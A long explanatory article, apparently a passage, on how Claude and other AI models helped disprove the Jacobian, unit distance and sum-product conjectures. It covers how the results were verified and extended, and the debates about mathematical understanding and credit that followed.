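Both first-hand sources suggest that Claude did a large part of the work. Alpöge thanked Claude for working, and Anthropic says Claude disproved the conjecture with the help of a prompt. Neither account is neutral, since Alpöge was joking and Anthropic sells access to Claude.

Several commentators think that Alpöge guided the search closely. According to The Next Web, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that the result had not come from a one-line prompt and that finding such a counterexample takes real insight. But he was still waiting for Alpöge's write-up, so he may have been inferring this from the difficulty of the problem. Ambhi Ganesan of IBM credits the result to someone who could steer the model well. A personal blog post, *The tool is not the author*, goes further and claims that Alpöge steered Claude towards promising regions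 while the model checked more candidates than a person could. No first-hand account supports this. Roytburg notes that Alpöge has spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem, which shows that he could have guided the search but not that he did.

The readings overlap, because Alpöge could have written a long prompt full of mathematical suggestions and then left Claude to work alone for the evening. That would fit his post, Anthropic's footnote and Naskręcki's remark.

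Indirect evidence from after the announcement makes it unlikely that a person gave Claude the geometric idea behind the map, which is to mark a root of a cubic. On 21 July Mathew told Roytburg that one could check the map but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Alpöge was still trying to understand the map himself, and the first geometric explanations came from other people. If Mathew or Alpöge had known the idea beforehand, he would probably have said so. A person may still have suggested the algebraic form of the map without knowing why it would work, and Claude's unpublished reasoning may contain the geometry.

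Later attempts to rediscover the map are less informative. Aaron Lou, a researcher at OpenAI, said that an internal version of the company's Codex model had found essentially the same counterexample on its own. The Next Web's report doesn't make clear whether this happened before or after Alpöge's post. If it happened before, it shows that a model could find the counterexample without Alpöge's help. If it happened after, Codex may have benefited from people already knowing to ask for a counterexample, even if nobody showed it the formula.

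In the forum post *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit tried to reconstruct the missing chain of thought. One instance of Fable was given the map and wrote instructions for discovering it without revealing it. A second instance followed the instructions, and SonOfLilit added or removed hints depending on how difficult the task proved. A successful run shows that Fable can find the map with the right hints. But the hints came from an instance that had been given the map, so the experiment can't show how Claude first found it.

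### Could Claude have just tried lots of polynomials?

Some commentators attribute the discovery to checking many possibilities. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, told Mashable that there are many polynomials and that checking them all is easy for machines but not for people. Olivia Buzek of IBM said that the model simply "tried more things".

In his post on What's new, Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the map. He calculates that making the determinant of a degree-7 map constant could mean satisfying as many as 1,299 equations, while a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients. Using the actual degrees of the map's three components, 7, 6 and 4, lowers the count to 679 equations, still far more than the 239 coefficients. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^114 maps to try, and Alpöge's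 map would not be among them because one of its coefficients is 12.

A search is much easier when it starts from the right form. Van den Essen derived the map by hand after choosing a suitable third component and requiring the other two to be as simple as possible. Claude may also have tried many candidates, but something must first have narrowed the possibilities enormously. That narrowing was the hard part, and the public record does not show how much of it Claude did.

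Claude may also have drawn on earlier mathematics. The commenter pred_ suspected that an older construction named after Vitushkin was in the training data, but acknowledged that there was still a gap between it and a counterexample.

A second possible source came up in September, when theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon a statement from a new paper on the conjecture by Ofer Gabber and others. In it, the paper's third author writes that an unfinished draft went online in January 2025 without their knowledge and that, as they understand it, AI models took it in 18 months later. The statement contains no evidence that Claude used the draft to find the map. The paper's main theorem, as theHigherGeometer quotes it in an earlier post, proves that the conjecture is true for a special class of maps. This could help someone rule out some maps when looking for a counterexample, but it comes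 nowhere near providing one.

### Checking the map

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that by the time he woke up on the morning after the final, others had verified the result and checked it in Lean, the proof assistant he works with. Li writes that people replying to Alpöge confirmed the constant determinant and the collision using symbolic algebra, numerical calculation and exact arithmetic with fractions. The symbolic algebra covers the determinant at every point, while numerical calculation alone would have left some doubt because it tests only particular points and involves rounding.

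Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of Mathematica code that do the whole check.

Ramos and colleagues followed with an independent verification in Isabelle, dated 20 July. They note that stable verification repositories, including one in Lean, had appeared the same day. The source file of their entry, *Theory Jacobian_Counterexample*, cites repositories by Cureton and Harrison.

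Ramos and colleagues define a polynomial as an expression built from constants and variables by addition, multiplication and whole-number powers, with the usual rules for derivatives. They then prove the following:

- For complex numbers, derivatives computed by these rules agree with those of calculus.
- The Jacobian determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 at every point.
- Three different points with rational coordinates have the same image.
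- A map with a polynomial inverse never sends two points to the same image, so this map has no polynomial inverse.
- The version of the map scaled to have determinant 1 is a counterexample too.
- Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged does not affect the determinant, which gives a counterexample in every dimension from three upwards.

The result holds over the complex numbers and every other field of characteristic zero, meaning every field that contains the rational numbers. Ramos and colleagues make no claim about two variables.

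Computing the determinant of the three-variable map takes only a few lines in Isabelle. The extension to higher dimensions takes several pages because it involves determinants of matrices of any size. AI helped engineer the proofs, but they are no less trustworthy for that, since Isabelle checks every step. People only have to check that the definitions and final statements, which are short in this case, mean what they should.

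Li's report, written on 20 July, still described the conjecture as officially unsolved because Alpöge had published no preprint and no journal had reviewed the result. Such caution is sensible for a long proof, and the Jacobian conjecture had a history of faulty proofs. Review would have added little here because a referee would have repeated a calculation that many people had already done.

### Why the unit distance proof took longer

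One map is enough to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and Claude's fits in a 216-character post. Checking it takes two finite calculations, one for the determinant and one for the points that the map sends to the same place. Neither requires knowing how Claude found the map or why it works.

The unit distance disproof gives no coordinates, and its point sets are far too large for a computer to list and count. The only way to check it was to follow the argument, which meant finding people who knew about class field towers.

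An argument also fails if any step it depends on is false. Li recalls that Yitang Zhang, who later became famous for his work on gaps between primes, worked on the Jacobian conjecture as a doctoral student. At his supervisor's request, he started from a lemma that turned out to be false, and the work that depended on it failed. Alpöge's map doesn't depend on any lemma, so it would be a counterexample even if Claude had reached it through faulty reasoning.

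This also made the Jacobian counterexample much easier to formalise than the unit distance proof. The Isabelle and Lean checks of the map needed little more than polynomial algebra, which both systems handle automatically. Formalising the unit distance proof takes a lot of algebraic number theory, and Morrison's Lean entry still lacked a proof in June.

It also affected the announcements. OpenAI had to find outside mathematicians to check its result before it could announce it with confidence, whereas Alpöge could post his map on a Sunday night and let anyone with a computer check it.

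### How experts judged Claude's part

In one of the most quoted assessments from the week of the announcement, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told New Scientist that the Jacobian conjecture was probably the biggest conjecture in whose proof or disproof AI had so far played a significant role. "A significant role" is careful wording, and it fits the evidence well. The same report, part of which Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture* reposted, says that experts considered it the most difficult mathematical problem AI had yet solved. That claim is harder to defend, because although the conjecture was certainly more famous than Erdős's, its fame and many failed proofs don't show how hard it was to find a counterexample.

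According to The Next Web, Gowers also said that AI had never before settled a question outside his own field that was famous enough for him to have heard of it. He found this amazing but did not declare mathematics finished, because one counterexample is much less than a new theory. Litt posted at two in the morning that he could not stop laughing.

Blumberg told Mashable that the result had not changed his expectations, because he thinks AI should be good at finding counterexamples. When a single calculation shows whether a candidate works, a model can make many mistakes and still end up with a correct answer. This supports a weaker version of his point, although his description of machines checking all the polynomials is not literally true.

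Buzzard, who spoke to Roytburg by 21 July, called it a big day and the counterexample a very exciting result. He did not think AI could yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tended to cover gaps with plausible filler. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced the Riemann zeta result, for which Claude had written a paper and helped produce a proof that Lean could check. This result was a proof rather than a counterexample, so Buzzard's description of what AI could not yet do was already becoming dated.

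He was also sceptical of machines as a source of questions, calling the ones they had come up with boring, obviously true or obviously false. On the Jacobian conjecture, at least, the question came from people. Keller posed it in 1939, and Mathew brought it up again.

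## What mathematics follows from the two counterexamples?

Within days, mathematicians were extending both results, often with the help of AI models. They raised the unit distance exponent and applied the same kind of number field to other problems. Alpöge's map also disproved several conjectures already known to imply the Jacobian conjecture, but it left the two-variable case open.

### A larger exponent

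Sawin raised the exponent from about 1 + 6 · 10^(−38) in the simplified proof to 1.014114, mainly by using small primes, which need fewer points for the same choices. The earlier proofs could use only primes that split completely in every field of the tower, and the smallest such prime typically grows exponentially with the number of ramified primes.

Sawin dropped this requirement. He allows a prime p to break up into factors of size p² instead of p, which gives half as many factors but admits primes as small as 2, 3 and 5. In the tower's group, applying the Frobenius element of p twice must now change nothing, which is easier to impose than requiring that applying it once change nothing.

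His tower starts from Q(√P), where P is the product of the 13 odd primes up to 43, and he uses 22 primes between 2 and 179 for the choices. The group needs at least 12 generators. With exactly 12, it has at most 36 relations, the limit of 12²/4 set by the Golod–Shafarevich criterion. He repeats the prime 2 up to 50 times and the largest primes up to 6 times, since the penalty for repeating a prime is smaller when the prime is small. He also proves a better bound on the loss from ideal classes. Per dimension of the lattice, the logarithm of the number of points is at most about 275, and the logarithm of the number of neighbours is about 3.88. The exponent therefore exceeds 1 by 3.88/275, or 0.0141.

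Sawin noted that he had not optimised these choices very carefully, and others quickly improved his exponent. On 21 May the blogger nor reached 1.03172 in *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem*, using 81 ramified primes and 1,264 primes for the choices, and then 1.03185 with a slightly different set. The blogger, who has no formal training in algebraic number theory, credits GPT-5.5 Pro with the construction and its proof, after "mild steering". In *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, Emmerich (2026) wrote a program that searches for better parameters and improved Sawin's exponent without changing his 13 primes.

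Around 25 May, Naslund reached the best exponent so far, 1.03583, by improving both the parameters and a step of the proof. Sawin had bounded the number of points with a packing argument, and Naslund used the volume per lattice point instead. The online table *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists the result as joint work between a person and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

The upper bound is still 4/3, so the remaining gap is about 0.2975. Better parameters alone cannot close it, because Sawin shows that his two main estimates can never give more than about 1.243, even with no loss from ideal classes.

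Lowering the upper bound looks hard too, because a simpler curve than Valtr's also allows about n^(4/3) pairs. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, Tao uses a parabola, counting two points as a pair if they differ by (t, t²) for some t. A grid n^(1/3) points wide and n^(2/3) points high then has about n^(4/3) pairs, because each point forms a pair with about n^(1/3) others.

### Does the result hold for every large n?

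The theorems of OpenAI and Sawin give point sets for infinitely many n, but not for every large n, because the sets come from a sequence of fields. Sawin shows how to find fields in his tower whose degree is any sufficiently large power of 2, so the closest suitable degree is always at least half the degree needed. Therefore, for every large N, some set of at most N points has an average of at least a constant times N^(δ/2) neighbours per point, where δ = 0.014114.

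To get a bound for every large n, we can take such a set for N = n and place as many separate copies of it in the plane as n points allow, adding spare points if necessary to reach n. The copies together have the same average number of neighbours as the original set, and the spare points at most halve that average. Therefore ν(n) is above n^1.007 for every sufficiently large n. The larger exponent, 1.014, is known only for infinitely many n.

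The same point sets disprove a stronger conjecture, which Erdős and Kenneth Falconer published in 1997. They proposed that if each of n points has at least k others at the same distance from it, where the distance may vary from point to point, then k is at most n^(o(1)). Morrison notes that in the new sets the average number of neighbours (points at distance 1) is a fixed positive power of n. Repeatedly removing any point with fewer than half the average number of neighbours leaves a set in which every point has at least half the original average. Some points must remain because no removal lowers the average.

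### The Mythos construction

Tao also describes a simpler construction that people found using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. After some optimisation of its parameters, the construction gives n^(1+c/log log log n) unit distances for some constant c > 0, which is better than Erdős's bound but weaker than OpenAI's.

The construction uses the fields Q(i, √q₁, …, √q_g) for more and more primes q₁, …, q_g. The root discriminants of these fields grow without limit, and the construction compensates by also increasing t, the number of primes that provide the choices. In a field of degree D, the choices give a gain of a factor of about 2^(tD/4), while the growing discriminant causes a loss of a factor of about g^(CgD) for some constant C. The gain exceeds the loss when t is a large enough multiple of g log g.

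The argument also avoids most of the theory of ideals. Let m be the product of the t primes. The argument looks for numbers w such that m divides ww̄, rather than requiring ww̄ = m. Each way of choosing between conjugate factors defines a sparser lattice on which this divisibility holds, and a theorem of Minkowski gives a short nonzero vector w in that lattice. Because w is short, ww̄ is m times a small number. There are relatively few such numbers, so by the pigeonhole principle many different w have the same value of ww̄, and hence the same length.

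The t primes have size about t log t, so by Tao's rough formula the excess over 1 is roughly a constant divided by log t. In Erdős's grid, log t grows like log log n. In the Mythos construction the degree is 2^(g+1), so n grows far faster than t, and log t grows only like log log log n.

This construction disproves the conjectured bound n^(1+C/log log n), which OpenAI gave its model. It does not disprove the slightly weaker conjecture that the exponent tends to 1, because the excess still tends to 0. Putting Golod–Shafarevich towers back into the construction recovers OpenAI's full result. Tao can easily imagine a history in which someone found the Mythos version first, as a natural modification of Erdős's construction, and someone else then improved it with towers.

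### Sums and products

In the same month as OpenAI's announcement, four mathematicians used fields of growing degree to disprove the sum-product conjecture, which is usually credited to Erdős and Szemerédi. For a finite set A of numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two elements and AA the set of all products. The numbers 1, 2, …, n have only 2n − 1 different sums but many more products, while the first n powers of 2 have only 2n − 1 different products but n(n + 1)/2 sums. The conjecture says that at least one of the two sets always has size |A|^(2−o(1)). In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed arbitrarily large finite sets A of real numbers for which A + A and AA both have size at most |A|^(2−c), for a fixed c > 0.

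The construction uses totally real fields of growing degree d with bounded root discriminant. Let P be the set of integers of the field whose values in all embeddings are close to some large number X. Let G be the set of units whose absolute values in all embeddings are between e^(−Y) and e^Y, for some constant Y. The set A consists of all products of an element of G and an element of P.

Each element of AA is a product of two elements of G and two elements of P. There are at most C^d|G| distinct products of two units from G, for some constant C, so AA has at most about C^d|A|²/|G| elements. G has roughly (cY)^d elements for another constant c, so a large enough Y makes AA smaller than |A|²/2^d. Multiplying by a unit from G increases any value by a factor of at most e^Y, so all the sums lie in a box that contains at most (C′e^Y)^d|A| integers, for a constant C′. A large enough X makes the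 factor (C′e^Y)^d a small power of |A|.

The size of A is also exponential in d, so the saving of 2^d is a fixed power of |A|. In a single field the saving would be only a constant, so the degree has to grow. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most. In October, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) addressed such constructions within one fixed field.

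The value of c is tiny. Bloom and colleagues sketch a proof that it can be at least 0.00000087. The effect is much larger for sums and products of more terms. Erdős had conjectured that either the sums or the products of k elements number at least |A|^(k−ε). For the new sets, both counts are below |A|^(C log k/log log k), where C is a constant.

People did almost all of this work, although OpenAI's result inspired them to try. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on and credit it with one lemma, which shows that different pairs from G and P give different products. The lemma is that if every value of a unit u has absolute value between 1/φ and φ, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, then u is 1 or −1. The proof uses u² + u^(−2) − 2, whose values are all at least 0 and less than 1. The product of these values is a whole number, so it must be 0, which forces u² = 1. This short argument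 replaced a more complicated theorem. Bloom's *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (31 May 2026) sketches this construction and the one for unit distances, and gives his view of where they came from.

AI models soon proved the result too. Alpöge announced that an agent based on Claude Mythos had done so autonomously, using the same basic construction. Huang (2026) ran a more informative experiment in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over $\mathbb{R}$ with GPT-5.5 Pro*. He gave GPT-5.5 Pro the theorem, told it the theorem had recently been proved, and asked it in turn for a plan, a proof and a critical review. The model found a correct proof in seven of eight trials, and in the remaining trial it identified the gap in its own argument. Two of the proofs use no units and instead take all the field's integers in a carefully shaped region.

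GPT-5.5 Pro could not have copied the idea from the unit distance proof, which had inspired the human discoverers, because web search was off and this version of the model dated from 23 April, before either disproof was public. But the human discoverers had to decide for themselves that the sum-product conjecture might be false, whereas the model's prompt stated that it was. Huang suggests removing this hint by asking for a proof and a disproof in separate runs, at about twice the cost.

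The fields have also helped with a problem about how far points can stay from lines drawn through other points. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) credits the decisive idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro, which suggested using a lattice of elements whose values in all embeddings add up to 0. This improved the exponent from 4/5 to 2/3, the best possible.

### Jacobian counterexamples in more variables

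To get from three variables to four, add a coordinate w that the map leaves unchanged:

(x, y, z, w) ↦ (F₁, F₂, F₃, w).

The table of partial derivatives gains one row and one column, whose only nonzero entry is a 1 where they meet, so the determinant is still −2. The points (0, 0, −1/4, 0) and (1, −3/2, 13/2, 0) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0, 0). Adding more coordinates in the same way gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

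There are many other counterexamples in three variables. One day after Alpöge's announcement, Gallagher published a family that includes, for every d ≥ 3, a map under which a typical point has d preimages. Gao explains the family with Speyer's tangent lines. The construction starts with a curve (p(w), q(w)), where p is a polynomial of degree d − 1 and q′ = wp′/2. A typical point of the plane lies on d tangents to this curve. The map that takes a tangent and a position along it to the corresponding point therefore has d preimages for a typical point, but its Jacobian determinant is 0 on the curve. Adding a third variable makes it possible to cancel the factor that is 0 there, provided p meets a few divisibility conditions. Choosing p = 4w − 3w² gives Alpöge's map.

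Gao extended the method from curves to higher-dimensional surfaces. He found maps in four variables for which a typical point has 5, 6 or 10 preimages, and proved that none of them comes from a three-variable map by adding an unchanged coordinate, even after polynomial changes of coordinates. The main idea was his, Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing, and Codex helped check the results and prove that the new maps are different.

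Counterexamples may be typical. In *On mappings with Jacobian one*, Jelonek (2026) considers the space of all polynomial maps in n variables with Jacobian determinant 1 and degree at most d. He proves that each component of this space consists either entirely of invertible maps or almost entirely of counterexamples. If the space has only one component for some n ≥ 3 and d ≥ 7, almost every map in it is a counterexample.

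### What the cubic reduction now gives

The 1982 reduction of Bass, Connell and Wright, once a route towards a proof, now turns Alpöge's map of degree 7 into cubic counterexamples.

The basic step replaces a product of two polynomials with terms of lower degree. If one component of a map contains the product PQ, the step adds two variables u and v, with new components u + P and v + Q, and subtracts (u + P)(v + Q) from the component that contains PQ. The product PQ cancels, leaving −uQ − vP − uv. If P has degree 3 and Q has degree 4, this replaces a term of degree 7 with terms of degree at most 5. Each change composes the map with an invertible map of determinant 1, so the result is still a counterexample. Repeating the step lowers the degree to 3, but no further, because the conjecture is true for degree 2.

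The number of variables depends on which products one chooses. Long applied the reduction directly and needed 39 variables, and Roy van Rijn got this down to 12. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (de Bondt, 2026) gives another cubic map in 12 variables. This map leads to one in 18 variables of the form x + H(x), where every term of H has degree exactly 3. For this form, Long had needed 79 variables and van Rijn 19.

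In 1983 Ludwik Drużkowski reduced the conjecture further, to maps in which each component of H is the cube of a linear expression. De Bondt now has a counterexample of this type in 90 variables, one fewer than in an earlier version.

### Which other conjectures fall

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture also disproves every conjecture that implies it. The most direct example is the Hessian conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture restricted to maps whose components are the partial derivatives of a single polynomial. Guowu Meng had shown that the Hessian conjecture in 2n variables implies the Jacobian conjecture in n variables.

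The components of Alpöge's map can be combined with three new variables a, b and c into the polynomial aF₁ + bF₂ + cF₃. Its derivatives with respect to a, b and c are F₁, F₂ and F₃, and its other three derivatives are 0 when a = b = c = 0. The map given by all six derivatives therefore still sends the three colliding points, with a, b and c set to 0, to one point. Its Jacobian determinant is −(−2)² = −4. Meng and Liang Yang later found a counterexample in five variables.

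Wenhua Zhao's vanishing conjecture is that if a polynomial P satisfies Δ^m(P^m) = 0 for every m ≥ 1, then Δ^m(P^(m+1)) = 0 for all large m. Here Δ is the Laplace operator, the sum of the second derivatives in each variable. Zhao had proved that his conjecture is equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture when both are stated for every number of variables, so the vanishing conjecture is also false. De Bondt gives a counterexample in 28 variables.

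Dixmier's conjecture is about the Weyl algebra Aₙ, which consists of all differential operators built from n variables x₁, …, xₙ and the derivatives ∂₁, …, ∂ₙ with respect to them. The order of multiplication matters, because ∂ᵢxᵢ − xᵢ∂ᵢ = 1 by the product rule. The conjecture is that every map from Aₙ to itself that preserves sums, products and constants has an inverse.

A polynomial map F with constant nonzero determinant gives such a map of Aₙ. Inverting F's table of partial derivatives requires division only by the determinant, which is constant, so the inverse has polynomial entries. These entries define operators D₁, …, Dₙ that act on F₁, …, Fₙ as ∂₁, …, ∂ₙ act on the variables. For example, F(x, y) = (x + y², y) gives D₁ = ∂₁ and D₂ = ∂₂ − 2y∂₁, so D₂(x + y²) = 2y − 2y = 0. The Dᵢ also commute with one another, so replacing each xᵢ by Fᵢ and each ∂ᵢ by Dᵢ preserves all the rules of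 Aₙ.

If this replacement had an inverse, every polynomial would be a polynomial in F₁, …, Fₙ, so F could not send two different points to the same place. Alpöge's map does send two different points to the same place, so Dixmier's conjecture is false for n = 3, and adding unchanged coordinates disproves it for every larger n. This argument does not settle n = 1 or n = 2. In *The generalized Dixmier conjecture and the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture*, Kanel-Belov and Fedorov (2026) mention a recent article by Zheglov on the case n = 1 but say they have not been able to fully understand its proof.

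A related conjecture was that every symplectic polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Symplectic maps preserve the pairing of positions and momenta in classical mechanics. Long disproved the conjecture with a map in four variables, the positions x and q and their two momenta. One component of the map, x(2 − 3xq), factorises, so the map has no polynomial inverse, for the same reason as Alpöge's.

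Kanel-Belov and Fedorov prove that Long's map has no counterpart in A₂, the quantum version of the four-variable space on which the map is defined. The map therefore does not disprove Dixmier's conjecture for n = 2. Their result also disproves Maxim Kontsevich's conjecture that every object in a large class of geometric objects, which includes the graph of Long's map, has a unique quantum counterpart.

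### The two-variable case

The Jacobian conjecture was first posed in two variables, and that case is still open according to papers from October and November 2026. Guccione, Guccione, Horruitiner and Valqui have extended Moh's result from degree 100 to degree 107. The new constructions do not help with this case because they need a third variable to keep the determinant constant.

Plane counterexamples do exist in arithmetic modulo a prime p, where p counts as 0. Even one variable is enough for a trivial counterexample, since the polynomial x − x^p has derivative 1 but sends both 0 and 1 to 0. A typical point has p preimages under this map, so mathematicians exclude such cases by requiring that the number of preimages not be divisible by p. Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu found plane counterexamples that satisfy this condition for every p. *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem*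 (Vasiu 2026) shows that a point can have any finite number of preimages under a locally invertible map of the plane in this setting.

These maps do not settle the question over the complex numbers. A complex counterexample would give one modulo p with degree less than p, for all sufficiently large p. Lang conjectures that no plane counterexample modulo p has degree less than p. This would imply the two-variable Jacobian conjecture.

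The two-variable Jacobian conjecture is also linked to the remaining cases of Dixmier's conjecture. By the replacement of variables and derivatives described above, Dixmier's conjecture for n = 2 implies the Jacobian conjecture in two variables. Kanel-Belov and Fedorov prove that the two-variable Jacobian conjecture implies a stronger form of Dixmier's conjecture for n = 1, which covers 2-by-2 matrices of differential operators. A two-variable counterexample would therefore disprove Dixmier's conjecture for n = 2, while a proof of the two-variable case would prove Dixmier's conjecture for n = 1.

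## Did the results bring understanding as well as answers, and who gets the credit?

On 28 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI was solving problems mathematicians had worked on for decades, and that they could not always follow the solutions. Its main example was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which OpenAI had presented in October. The conjecture says that, for shapes given by polynomial equations, certain topological features always come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside them. According to the Russian newspaper Vek's *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026), OpenAI's proof covers abelian varieties with complex multiplication, the unusually symmetric shapes from which CM fields take their name. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, told the Financial Times that the proof let him avoid some technical complications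 in his own research. He welcomed it but did not know whether anyone understood it even now, which he thought put everyone in a very strange position.

*Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ* (Vek and Mamrov, 2026) summarises the report without mentioning the unit distance or Jacobian disproof. Its other main example is the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kim's complaint fits the two disproofs much less well.

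### Checking, explaining and finding

Understanding a result can mean knowing that it is true, seeing why it is true, or learning how anyone came to think of it. Kevin Buzzard illustrated the difference between knowing that and seeing why for Roytburg. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he doesn't need a calculator to know the answer is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. A calculator would also expose the mistake, but the rule about odd numbers explains it and rules out every other even answer.

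AI can now supply knowledge without explaining it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed Lean's checks, but that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Vek adds that mathematicians had not yet confirmed that the Hodge proof was correct.

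Experts could check the unit distance proof only by understanding it, so OpenAI could hardly have announced it with confidence before anyone understood it. Alon and colleagues had understood and checked it by the day of the announcement, and they describe their version in their abstract as "digested, human-verified". OpenAI's rewritten summary of the model's working text also outlines how the model reached the proof.

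Anyone can check the Jacobian map by calculation, but the calculation doesn't explain why it works. Akhil Mathew made this complaint to Roytburg two days after the World Cup final, and an explanation soon followed. The map takes a cubic with one root marked and removes the mark. Three points can therefore map to the same point, because a cubic can have three different roots to mark. It is still a little mysterious that the marked cubics form an exact copy of three-dimensional space.

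How Claude found the map remains unknown, but van den Essen's derivation by hand shows how someone could have found it, which may be just as useful for learning the mathematics. Mathematicians seldom publish the failed attempts behind their own proofs, so their readers are used to proofs that do not show how they were found. Knowing how Claude found the map matters more for judging Claude than for understanding the Jacobian conjecture.

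### Did people learn anything new?

When Bloom assesses an AI-generated proof, he asks whether it has taught us something new about the problem. In the companion paper, he gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the unit distance proof has helped us understand discrete geometry better. The proof showed that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than people had suspected, and that the number theory involved can be very deep. But he notes that it brought no powerful new geometric tools or structural results, which a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have needed.

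Later work supports a stronger yes, because Bloom and three others soon used fields of growing degree to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

People also understand the method well enough to say where it stops working, which a certificate that the proof was correct would not have shown them. In the companion paper, Sawin considers using similar fields for Erdős's other problem of 1946, the smallest number of different distances. Each usable prime ideal doubles the number of choices in the unit distance construction, but for different distances, a prime ideal of size q lowers the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/q. Sawin estimates that this is far too little to make up for the larger discriminants of fields in which enough small primes behave as required. He finds a similar but worse obstacle for unit distances in three dimensions.

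Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people had built, Mamrov reports. In her view, the role of mathematics has always included building and understanding such structures as well as proving results. The unit distance proof also fits her description, since people had developed both the ideals and the class field towers it uses.

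But people's own work also depends on earlier mathematics. Erdős's grid relies on facts about sums of two squares that were already old in 1946, and nobody credits his bound to the mathematicians who discovered them. Caraiani's argument shows that the model needed human mathematics, but it leaves open how much the model added. Building structures may not remain a human job either. In a footnote to his remarks in the companion paper, Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

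Buzzard told Roytburg that people understand a result once it fits in their brain and they could work it out again from the idea behind it. By that standard, some people now understand each disproof. Alon and colleagues proved the unit distance theorem again with a different tower, and Gao used Speyer's tangent lines to build new counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture.

A problem with Buzzard's test is that machines may pass it too. In seven of Huang's eight trials, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a correct proof when given only the statement that the sum-product conjecture is false. The test could be limited to human brains, but then understanding would depend on whose brain it is. Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the unit distance proof in detail.

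In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers and mathematicians Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede set a more demanding standard. They argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A proof also lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can go through the proof themselves. De Toffoli and Duede think that the large number of formal proofs from AI, which computers can check without anyone understanding them, may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof.

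They mention the Erdős disproof as an early case of AI settling an important conjecture, but it meets their standard because its argument is in ordinary mathematical language and a graduate student in number theory can follow it.

The Jacobian calculation is a harder case for them. It is easy to share, every step is intelligible and nobody has to trust anybody, yet it gives no insight. Alpöge's map disproved the conjecture whether or not anyone could explain it, so insight can't be part of the definition of a proof. As Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A sequence can meet this definition even if nobody understands it. Insight is more useful for judging how good a proof is than for deciding whether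 something is a proof.

There is still a good reason to want understanding. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Charton, who defends the use of AI to write formal proofs, told Physics World that Lean proofs can also be translated into sketches and lemmas that a mathematician can engage with. If he is right, a proof that nobody understands may become understandable once it is translated, though Alpöge's 250,000 pages show that a first translation can go badly.

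The two disproofs may also be unusually favourable cases, because both are short and settled famous problems, so leading mathematicians spent time on them. Most AI proofs will not get that much attention. Bloom complained in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao warned that proofs could go from being scarce to being too many to handle, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Gowers fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously, with no community of people left who understand it.

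### Whose name goes on the result?

Readers can't tell who had the ideas from the names attached to the two results. The only author named on OpenAI's original unit distance paper, as Quanta Magazine notes, is "OpenAI", rather than the model or any of the people who tested it. Alpöge announced the Jacobian map under his own name, with thanks to Mathew and Claude, and mathematicians now call it his. De Bondt's paper on its consequences, for example, has "Alpöge's counterexample" in the title.

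Alon and colleagues write that their main theorem "is due to an internal model at OpenAI", and put their own nine names on the simplified proof and the commentary. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems alongside a job at a customer-service company, told Quanta that a lot of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", because the ideas were not his. He digests, simplifies and generalises the ideas, and he says the resulting proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's.

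Erdős would have paid $500 for a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, so Bloom says unambiguously that the AI has solved a $500 problem. A foundation in Iowa has promised to honour Erdős's prizes, so someone would have to be chosen to receive the money.

Buzzard thinks the lasting honour goes to whoever asks the question. He told Roytburg he considers it no coincidence that the Riemann hypothesis and Keller's Jacobian problem are named after the people who posed them. By that standard, Erdős and Keller would get the main credit, regardless of who found the answers. But a problem's name doesn't always identify who posed it. The Jacobian conjecture carries the name of Jacobi, who died in 1851, decades before Kraus or Keller stated it.

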